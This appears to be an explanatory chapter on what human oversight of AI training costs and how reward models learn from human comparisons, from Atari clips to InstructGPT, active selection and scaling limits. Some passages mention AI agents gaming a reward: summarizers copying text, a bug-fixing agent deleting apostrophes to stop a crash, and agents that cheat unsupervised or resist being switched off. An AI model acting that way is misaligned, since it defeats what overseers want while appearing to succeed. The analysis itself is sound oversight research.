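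Longer tasks also raise t. Suppose each task would take a person 11.3 hours, the lowest of METR's uncertain estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. If checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, each judgment takes 68 minutes, and judging 100,000 attempts once costs $11.3 million. If checking takes half as long as doing, the cost is $56.5 million. Both fractions are assumptions. Even where checking is easier than doing, whether anyone can afford it depends on how much easier it is.

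### What happens when reviewers fall behind

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company as its engineers started using AI to write code. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

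By the end of that period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61. Reviewing them all as thoroughly as before would probably have taken well over three times as many hours.

The company did not put in those hours. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

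The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, but approved roughly twice as many without comment afterwards, so careful review grew with the number of reviewers and not with the amount of code. The share of pull requests that received comments fell from 39% to 21%, but because the volume had grown, reviewers still commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. The number without comments grew much faster. The company measured success by merged pull requests, which reflected only the increase in output.

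He and colleagues also found that pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final decision than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This comparison is weaker evidence than the overall counts, because engineers may have used AI for more complicated changes.

A manager could reply that the company had been reviewing too much. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures would miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to change in two years. The study also covers only one company, which gave its engineers unlimited use of AI tools, so other companies may have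 had a smaller increase in work to handle.

Those pull requests were finished work that engineers had decided to submit. Training produces far more attempts. Amazon's two weeks of training runs involved perhaps 1.6 million attempts, and reviewing each one for half an hour would take about 800,000 hours. Amazon would need about 10,000 engineers reviewing full time for those two weeks.

### What AI companies spend

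The richest AI companies could easily pay for human review of a single run like the one in the 100,000-attempt example. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports from the filing that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. The $5 million for half-hour reviews of all 100,000 attempts is less than 0.1 per cent of either figure. A company of that size would find it harder to recruit enough qualified people for run after run and to get their judgments back while those judgments still describe the current policy.

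The filing's computing figure does not show what Anthropic pays people to judge its models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion*, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies labelled data, and hired its chief executive. That payment does not show what labelling costs either, because it bought a share of the company rather than a year's supply of labels.

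An unconfirmed figure for OpenAI comes closer. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* relays a forecast that the company would spend $500 million on training data in one year and less later. The forecast comes from another outlet's report on internal documents. Training data can also include licensed books and articles, so human judgments may be a small part of that spending.

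Even if OpenAI spent the whole $500 million on reviewers at $100 an hour, it would get 5 million hours of review, enough to judge 10 million attempts once at half an hour each. At two sandboxes per attempt, one unit of DeepSeek's system could run that many attempts in about a week if it were used only for training.

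## How does a reward model turn a few human judgments into many rewards?

A reward model reduces the human time that oversight takes by reducing the number of judgments, although each judgment takes as long as before. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the version of reward modelling that later work on language models extended. Others had already learned rewards from human feedback, but only for much simpler tasks. Christiano's group applied the idea to Atari games and simulated robots.

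### Comparing pairs of clips

In Pong, an untrained agent moves its paddle more or less at random. The software blacks out the score so the agent cannot read it. It then cuts two clips of about 1.7 seconds from the agent's play and shows them to a person, who presses an arrow key to choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell". The software discards the "can't tell" answers and stores the rest.

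The judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They played each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it, and were told to pick the clip in which better things happened. In Pong, for example, knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle was good and missing it was bad.

The reward model is a neural network that takes the last four frames of the game and predicts the reward for that moment. Training adjusts the network until the clips that people preferred tend to have higher total predicted reward than the clips they rejected. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible, as it would with the game's own score.

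All of this happens at the same time. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that earlier clips did not show, such as long rallies. So the software keeps cutting new clips from the agent's current play and updating the reward model with people's answers. For Atari, people made the first 500 comparisons on the play of an untrained agent, and the requests became less frequent as training went on. The reward model used only the latest 3,000 answers, which kept it close to what the agent was doing. Collecting every comparison at the start worked poorly.

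Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them because they found that people's comparisons were much more consistent. People may struggle to decide whether a wobbling robot deserves a 4 or a 6, but they can more easily tell which of two robots wobbles less. Even with human error removed, a reward model for the simulated robots did much better when it learned from comparisons than when it learned from each clip's exact total reward, probably because those totals varied so widely. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

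### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison shows which clip a person prefers, but not by how much or because of which moment. To get a reward for each moment, the method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, and that they do so more reliably when the difference is larger:

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards of the two clips, summed over all their moments. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to get scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other.

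Suppose the predicted totals are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the first clip has a 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 73% chance of being the person's choice. The loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was, is

loss = −ln P(the clip the person chose)

If the person agrees and chooses the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chooses the second clip, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, or 0.81. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of these losses over the stored comparisons.

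A surprising answer changes the reward model more than an expected one. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the difference in total rewards is the probability that the model gave to the clip the person rejected. If the model gave the two clips probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the slope is 0.27 when the person agrees with the model and 0.73 when they disagree, so disagreement pushes the totals almost three times as hard.

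A single comparison of two Atari clips cannot show which of the 25 time steps in each clip mattered. But over hundreds of comparisons, frames in which the ball passes the opponent's paddle keep appearing in the preferred clips, while the rest of the picture varies. The network can then learn to give those frames a high reward, even in play that nobody has watched.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If the network added 5 to the reward at every moment, the totals for two clips of equal length would rise by the same amount and the probability would not change. The software therefore rescales the rewards to a fixed average and spread before the agent trains on them.

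The formula has trouble with careless mistakes. If the totals are 10 and 0, it gives the second clip a chance of about 0.005%. A person who pressed the wrong key would produce a loss of 10, as much as 32 correct answers in the example above, and training would distort the rewards to accommodate the slip. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time:

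P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.1 × 0.5

With this allowance, the predicted chance always stays between 5% and 95%, so the loss on any answer is at most −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The 73% in the example becomes 71%. The allowance makes sense because people get distracted at about the same rate no matter how obvious the right answer is.

### What the first experiments achieved

With 700 human comparisons per task, agents on eight simulated robot tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The human comparisons were 50 to 100 percent as useful as error-free ones that software generated from the true reward, except on one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were more useful. People had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided the agent better than the bonus for staying upright in the hand-written reward.

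The researchers also taught behaviours that had no existing reward function. They used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and land upright. They used 800 to teach another robot to run on one leg. In the driving game Enduro, they used about 1,300 to teach an agent to keep level with other cars instead of overtaking them, although changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so these results do not show that an outsider could teach the same behaviours as quickly.

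Each of the seven Atari games used 5,500 human comparisons. With error-free comparisons, agents matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. They learned more slowly on Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never matched it on Space Invaders and Breakout, though they improved a lot. Agents trained on human comparisons usually did as well as those trained on error-free ones or slightly worse, except on Q\*bert, where the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

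In Enduro's normal racing mode, the agent trained on human judgments beat the standard algorithm trained on the game's score. An agent moving at random seldom overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas people tended to prefer any clip in which the agent was making progress towards overtaking. Each result with human judgments came from a single training run, so small differences between games may be due to chance.

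An Atari run lasted 50 million time steps, or about 930 hours of play. The 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 of those steps, or 0.55%. The reward model supplied a reward at every step, which gave about 9,000 rewards for each comparison. Christiano and colleagues report that humans gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and estimate that the method cut the need for human feedback by a factor of roughly 1,000.

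### Why the price was so low

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates the labour for an Atari game at about $36, based on five hours at the US minimum wage for around 5,000 comparisons. Computing cost about $25, for one day on a rented machine with a single graphics processor. The paper concludes that reducing human feedback further would bring diminishing returns, because the two costs were already similar.

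Expert comparisons cost much more. An Atari comparison took an unskilled person three to five seconds. At the accounting company, an engineer needs an hour to read and compare two patches for the same bug. Making 5,500 comparisons would take one engineer 5,500 hours, or almost three years, and cost $550,000. This is much less than the $5 million it would cost to review all 100,000 attempts in the earlier example, but about 15,000 times the price of the Atari judgments.

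Short clips would not help the engineer much either. A viewer can see a point being won in two seconds of Pong, but can tell almost nothing about whether a finished patch will be good from watching an agent edit a file for that long. There is also no reason to expect that accounting software would need as few comparisons as Pong did.

### Separating the goal from the behaviour

Leike and colleagues argue for keeping the reward model separate from the policy, so that the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. Training the policy directly on people's feedback about its actions would be simpler, but the separation saves feedback, lets developers upgrade the agent, and makes it easier to find out why an agent misbehaves.

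Suppose the bug-fixing agent stops the export from crashing by deleting every apostrophe from customers' names. The developers can look up the reward the model gave this patch. If the reward was high, the reward model is wrong about the goal, and the developers should compare more patches of this kind. If the reward was low, the reward model was right and the policy has not yet learned to follow it, so more training or a better learning algorithm may be enough. An agent that learned directly from feedback on its actions would have no separate reward to check.

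Leike and colleagues say that people who understand the reward function know what the agent is optimizing for. A ten-line formula is easier to understand than a neural network. Developers can test a reward model on as many patches as they like, but they learn only how it treats the kinds of patches they thought to try.

Proponents of reward modelling hope that a good enough reward model would deal with all the problems that come from a badly specified goal, including agents that cheat when unsupervised or resist being switched off. They argue that if acceptable behaviour is possible at all, some reward function makes it the best policy. This shows that a suitable reward function exists, but not that a reward model can learn it from a limited number of judgments.

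Reward modelling is also less useful when judging an answer is as hard as producing it. If an agent answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question, a person who doesn't know the answer cannot tell whether it is right. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also asking the agent for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

### How the method reached language models

A language model can take the place of the game-playing agent. Its situation is the text so far, its action is the next word or piece of a word, and its finished answer replaces the clip. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used this approach with very few judgments to make a model continue passages in a positive or physically descriptive style. The approach was less successful at summarization, where the models learned to copy sentences from the original text.

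The copying came partly from the human judgments. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the people judging the earlier summaries preferred copied text and often disagreed with the researchers about quality. A reward model trained on their answers would learn to reward copying. Stiennon's group at OpenAI therefore gave its contractors detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

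The contractors read Reddit posts and chose the better of two summaries. The final dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. The reward model started as a language model that could already summarize, with an added output layer that produced a single score. It was trained with the same loss as the Atari reward model. It scored only whole summaries, so there were no scores within a summary to add up.

The policy then trained on this score minus a penalty:

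reward = score − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the policy being trained gives to the summary, p_old is the probability that the model gave it before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a summary ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β points. The penalty encourages varied summaries and discourages text unlike the text the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are less reliable for such unfamiliar text.

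In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those Reddit users had written. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate those users' summaries, the figure was 43%. The reward model also worked to some extent on news articles, which it had never trained on. Its largest version agreed with people's choices there 66.5% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (66.9%).

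ROUGE, a widely used formula that scores a summary by its overlap with one written by a person, did much worse. It agreed with people about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models and about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the models trained with human feedback.

When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version less often than human judges did (62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4%). The project also took thousands of hours of labelling, and training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent number of high-quality summaries written by people, so their results do not show whether comparisons were a better use of the money than written summaries.

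Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might ask. The result was InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Its training had three stages:

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model).
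2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 further prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts for which there were no human judgments at all, and trained on the reward model's scores.

Ranking yields more comparisons from each reading. Four ranked answers contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36, so the 33,207 rankings produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so they carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons. When the researchers mixed pairs from different prompts, the reward model began to memorize them after a single pass. Processing each prompt's pairs together solved this.

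| Study | Task | Human judgments | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Simulated robots | 700 comparisons per task | Two clips of 1.5 seconds |
| Christiano and colleagues | Atari games | 5,500 comparisons per game | Two clips of 1.7 seconds |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 comparisons | Two summaries |
| Ouyang and colleagues | General requests | 33,207 rankings | Four to nine answers |

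The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. When both models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. This suggested that the method could meet the requirement that aligned models cost little more than others, at least for models and tasks of that time.

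In a handful of selected examples, InstructGPT also followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although very few of the human judgments covered either. The reward model applied the contractors' judging habits just as widely. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had told the contractors to reward humility. To save money, they had usually asked only one contractor to judge each set of answers, and contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

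By 2025, learned rewards supplied a smaller part of the training signal because verifiable rewards had replaced them for much of the training in mathematics and code. DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, on rule-based rewards for reasoning problems and on reward models for more general requests. In this kind of training, the reward model scores what a program cannot check, such as whether an answer is helpful. The bug-fixing agent might train on tests that check whether the crash is gone and on a reward model that scores whether the next programmer can follow the code.

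### Do people really add up rewards?

The Bradley-Terry formula in the Atari experiments assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards within it. For example, one clip might show a fast car heading straight for a brick wall, unable to stop, but end before the car hits. Another might show the car swerving out of a likely crash and only scraping its side. The first clip has a higher summed reward because it contains no damage, yet most people would probably prefer the driving in the second.

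This example comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, who propose that people judge clips by regret. Regret measures how much worse the agent did than the best it could have done from the same starting point. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

where R is the summed reward in the clip and V is the most reward that the agent could still collect from a given situation. The formula for the preference stays the same, except that lower regret takes the place of higher summed reward.

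Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a crash and 5 for a scrape. The first car starts in safety with V = 0, receives no penalty during the clip and ends with V = −100, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second car starts where a scrape is the best possible outcome, so V = −5. It receives the 5-point penalty and ends in safety, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The first clip therefore has a summed reward 5 points higher than the second, even though its regret is 100 points worse.

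To test which model better fits real choices, the researchers recruited people online and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a small grid. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a little on most moves. After removing participants who had not understood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person actually made. The regret model fit better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

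The difference mattered most when there were few comparisons. With about 180 or more, both models produced rewards that led to nearly perfect deliveries. With between about 20 and 90, the regret model did so more often. The test favoured the summed-reward model, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help it. Without those comparisons, the summed-reward model produced a van that did worse than one moving at random.

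Because the formula sums reward over each clip, adding the same amount to every step doesn't change the choices it predicts between clips of equal length. No number of such comparisons can tell the original reward from the changed one, even though the two can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the van should reach its destination quickly and loses a point for every step. Adding 2 to every step gives the van a point per step instead, and the best policy is then to drive around forever. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes, although their stated reason was that the timing of an episode's end could reveal information about the task.

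Their instructions may also have made the assumption more accurate. Contractors were told to consider only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there, which amounts to asking them to judge by summed reward. Even so, the preference for cars that were about to overtake in Enduro looks more like a judgment about what would happen next. Knox and colleagues think people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is put.

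Regret is harder to use because calculating it requires the best achievable result from each situation, under a reward that the software is still learning. The researchers could approximate this on a small grid, but doing so for an Atari game or a large body of code would take much more computation. The regret model also assumes that people recognize the best course of action when they see it, which becomes less likely as the work gets harder.

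Both models still assume that a given gap in quality always produces the same odds. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines where this kind of rule fails in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two AI models. It also analyses OpenAI's published dataset of human comparisons between summaries, with a formula that lets the effect of a quality gap depend on who is judging and on how closely related the sources of the two summaries are.

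The choice between regret and summed reward matters less when people compare finished work. The two models make identical predictions if both attempts start from the same point, run to the end and have predictable results, as with two complete answers to one prompt or two finished patches for the same bug. If the accounting company showed its engineers short excerpts from the middle of the agent's work to save time, it would have to consider whether they were judging what the agent had done so far or where it seemed to be going.

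## How many judgments are needed, and which are worth paying for?

Suppose the accounting company sets aside $100,000, which buys 1,000 hours of its engineers' time. At an hour per comparison, that is enough for 1,000 comparisons, less than a fifth of the number used for each Atari game. The company has to decide which patches its engineers should judge and whether they should compare, score or comment on them. It must also decide whether one careful hour-long judgment is more useful than ten six-minute ones, and when to stop paying for more.

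### When another judgment is worth its cost

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study an agent that incurs a query cost, c, each time it observes its reward. At every step, the agent chooses an action and whether to observe the reward for it. The agent earns the reward either way, and it aims to maximize total reward minus total query cost.

For example, the bug-fixing agent might have two ways of fixing a crash. Engineers accept 60% of the patches made by the familiar method. The new method is equally likely to be one whose patches they always accept or one whose patches they never accept. An accepted patch earns 1 point, and a review costs the equivalent of 0.25 points. Trying the new method once loses 0.1 points on average, because its expected acceptance rate is only 50%. But if an engineer reviews the result, the agent learns which kind of method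 it is. Half the time it will switch and gain 0.4 points on every later bug, so

net value of one review = 0.2 × (later bugs) − 0.1 − c

The review yields a net gain of 19.65 points if there are 100 later bugs, but a net loss of 0.15 points if there is only one, in which case the agent should keep to the familiar method. Without a review, the agent learns nothing from the trial, so it has no reason to try the new method. A review is worth less when fewer bugs remain, so the best plan is to request reviews early and then stop for good.

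The calculation is harder when one review isn't enough to change the agent's choice. Suppose the new method's acceptance rate is equally likely to be 70% or 40%. One accepted patch raises the agent's estimate from 55% to 59%, still below the 60% needed to switch. An agent that looks only one review ahead would therefore value the review at zero and stop asking. But two accepted patches in a row would raise the estimate to 63% and make the agent switch. With 1,000 later bugs, the chance of this adds about 8.5 points to the expected total, compared with 0.6 points lost to the two trials and reviews.

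Finding an exact answer therefore requires considering every possible sequence of future reviews. Krueger and colleagues calculate that for K options and n steps, the number of possible situations grows in proportion to n^(2K). One of their experiments had six options and 10,000 steps, which gives about 10^48. They instead used a rule of thumb that estimates how many reviews the second-best option would need to catch up with the best. Reviewing continues only while that many reviews would cost little compared with the expected loss from committing now. This rule never quite beat the alternatives at a given price, but it did better when the price changed.

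Some judgments are worthless because they cannot help an agent choose what to do. Every chess game starts from the same position, so judging that position cannot help a player choose between moves. Likewise, if the bug-fixing agent always opens the bug report first, an engineer gains nothing by grading that step. In a test environment with a long corridor that forked only at the end, agents that estimated the value of learning each reward did better because they did not ask about the corridor. But in a simple chain of states, they asked too often and did worse than agents that queried every state the same number of times.

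### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

With a reward model, the value of a judgment is even harder to calculate, because judging one patch also changes the predicted rewards of similar patches. Christiano and colleagues therefore approximated it. They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the stored comparisons. The software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as people would judge and kept those on which the models disagreed most.

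Suppose the three models give the first clip in a pair a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, and for another pair all three give 50%. The average is the same for both pairs. On the first pair, the models have learned different things from the same data, and a person's answer would help to correct them. The clips in the second pair may be equally good, in which case a person's answer would be nearly random.

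On some tasks, choosing comparisons by how much the models disagreed worked worse than choosing them at random. Christiano's group called the method crude and said that the expected value of the information would be a better guide. Disagreement shows where the models are uncertain, but they may be uncertain about behaviour that makes no difference to the final policy.

Recent studies of language models have reached conflicting results. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt. An ensemble estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, a selection rule picked two answers, and another language model judged them. The researchers used the resulting comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons directly,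 without a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points, on standard tests.

| How the two answers were chosen | Fine-tuned language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| One small and one large model, with no judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |

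Choosing the most uncertain comparisons was worse than random choice for fine-tuning and made no significant difference for the reward model. Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality worked much better. With rules of this kind, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random ones. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match the results of using the full dataset without active selection. Melikidze and colleagues think large gaps help because the judge's answers are clearer.

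The method in the last row of the table used no judgments. It always paired an answer from a very small model with one from a much larger model of the same family and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. This was enough for fine-tuning with DPO, and therefore much of the gain came from the gap in quality between the answers, not from the judge. But it produced a far worse reward model than random selection did, which matters to an overseer who wants to score new behaviour.

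*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection. Its method chose the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted gap. Across four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, it did about as well as random choice, but each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Because all the answers came from the policy in training, they probably varied less than answers from 30 different models. This may explain why looking for large gaps helped less.

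Active selection did help in one case, when Oh and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters to avoid harmful answers. Some runs with random selection collapsed and lost much of their general ability, while those with active selection did not. Both studies used AI judges, whose labels are cheap. A company that pays $100 for a comparison could easily afford 20 times as much computing if the extra computing reduced the number of comparisons needed, but Oh's group found no such reduction.

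The largest claimed saving is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that reports matching the results of standard training on 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000. The standard training compared only answers from the original model. The new method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, collected new answers from the updated policy, and used the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. It also added a small positive amount to every training signal, which prevented the sudden drops in performance that had affected earlier online methods.

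Better selection is therefore only one of several changes behind the tenfold saving. The comparisons also came from a simulated judge, a large reward model trained on real human feedback. Asghari and colleagues expect 1 million comparisons with their method to match 1 billion under standard training, but this extrapolates far beyond the 200,000 prompts they had to train on.

Researchers have not settled in theory which selection rule is best either. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that many existing rules come from the classical design of experiments and do not suit comparisons, and they propose two replacements that needed fewer labels in their tests.

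### How much a person can convey in a minute

The answer to a comparison carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If the reward model correctly predicts a 73% chance that one clip will be preferred, the answer carries 0.84 bits on average. A contractor comparing Atari clips at about four seconds each could supply at most 15 bits a minute, while an engineer who needs an hour to compare two patches supplies at most one bit in that time.

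A score from 1 to 5 can carry up to 2.3 bits, more than the one bit from comparing two options, but only if the rater uses the scale consistently over time. People's scores were less consistent than their comparisons in the Atari and robot experiments, which reduces that advantage. Rankings avoid this problem and make better use of the time an engineer spends understanding a bug. Suppose she needs 40 minutes to understand it and 10 minutes to read each patch. Comparing two patches takes an hour and gives one bit. Ranking four takes 80 minutes and gives up to 4.6 bits, because four patches can be ordered in 24 ways. The ranking conveys about 3.4 times as much per hour, if she can tell the middle two apart.

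Christiano and colleagues found a similar fixed overhead in judging time when they varied the length of the clips. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so comparing two short clips took hardly longer than comparing two still frames. Getting the same result with still frames would have taken many more comparisons. Once clips were long enough, judging time grew in proportion to their length.

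Longer clips helped significantly more per clip but significantly less per frame, because one answer had to cover more behaviour. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest clips whose judging time grew in proportion to length. For the accounting company, the equivalent is the smallest piece of work an engineer can judge without spending most of her time understanding the background.

A written critique can convey far more than a comparison because it can identify the faulty line and explain what is wrong with it. But a reward model trained only on which patch won cannot use that explanation, so another part of the training has to use it. In the video study by Cen and colleagues, for example, a language model used the critiques to revise its descriptions. Checking and criticizing one description took about as long as 225 Atari comparisons, but the tasks are too different to infer from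 this which kind of judgment is more useful for training per minute.

Counting bits also treats all information as equally valuable. A surprising verdict on a kind of patch the agent never produces carries a full bit but does not improve the agent.

### Many quick judgments or a few careful ones

The accounting company can buy ten six-minute reviews for the price of one hour-long review. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice with questions that have known answers, such as whether a sentence is a plausible continuation of a passage. They set notional prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a less reliable one from a small language model. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget.

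| Budget | Share of labels that were cheap in the best mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A $65 budget bought too few correct labels for the model to learn much, so hundreds of cheap ones worked better. At $257, the best mix was about half the money on each kind. The model learned most of what it could from the cheap labels, then improved further with the correct ones. At $1,025, the best mix put only about 4% of the money into cheap labels, and at $4,097 they were no longer worth buying.

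Mallen and Belrose also tried asking for correct labels on the examples where the model's predictions were least confident. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257 and made no difference at the other budgets. Adding two worked examples to each prompt helped more at $65, raising accuracy from 70% to 75%. Larger models also needed fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a multiple-choice test after training on ten examples, although this may partly reflect its earlier training.

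If prices and mistakes at the accounting company worked as they did in the study, the company should spend nearly all of its $100,000 on careful reviews. At $100 each, that budget would cover at most 1,000 of them. But the cheap labels in the study came from a model trained on 8,000 correct answers, and the study's budgets did not include the cost of those answers. Engineers in a hurry may also make different mistakes from a small model, and more glances would not correct the mistakes that the engineers have in common.

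Evidence from much larger datasets also favours careful judgments. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million public comparisons between answers from language models, many of them labelled by other models. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve their initial reward model, whereas adding comparisons that had passed their checks improved it steadily. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 290,000 checked comparisons, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

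Annotators first verified a small set of comparisons, which language models then used as examples when labelling more. For every verified comparison that the reward model got wrong, the software retrieved eight similar ones to label next. For those the reward model got right, the software retrieved fewer as the model's confidence rose, so a correct prediction with 73% confidence led to three. Unlike selection by disagreement, this method relies on errors that people have already confirmed.

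How the annotators worked made a large difference. Liu and colleagues' initial reward model averaged 71.0 on their benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their checks raised the score by 0.4 points. When they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt would need, the gain was 1.1 points. It rose to 3.2 points when they also followed a detailed procedure that required looking up facts and having code run. The company that built these reward models ran the tests itself, and the scores measure agreement with benchmark answers rather than the behaviour of agents trained on the rewards. The result still suggests that the accounting company should let its engineers run the code, even if they then judge fewer patches.

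### Diminishing returns

Sample-complexity theory asks how many judgments a given improvement requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on how much a policy can gain from M comparisons:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. K limits how far training may move the policy from its starting point. That distance is the average of ln(p_new / p_old), which also appears in the penalty used for the summarization models.

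M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so the policy can at most learn which of those is best. The best of a large group improves very slowly as the group grows. For example, the tallest of 10,000 men is usually only about 4 centimetres taller than the tallest of 1,000.

Suppose every answer is relevant (p = 1) and K is large enough not to matter. With 5,500 comparisons the limit is 4.31 standard deviations above the average answer, and with 55,000 it is 4.82. Raising the limit by this 12% would increase the accounting company's cost from $550,000 to $5.5 million.

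To test the pattern, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, had each one choose the best of up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest true quality it reached. For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln M accounted for 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, so the steep fall in returns is better established than the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

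The proof assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed. A real reward model is useful because similar answers tend to be similarly good, and the theory allows for this only through p. The proof also assumes that nobody uses information about quality to choose which pairs to compare. The limit therefore does not apply to active selection or to comparisons of an improving policy's latest answers, and does not contradict the savings that Google DeepMind reported.

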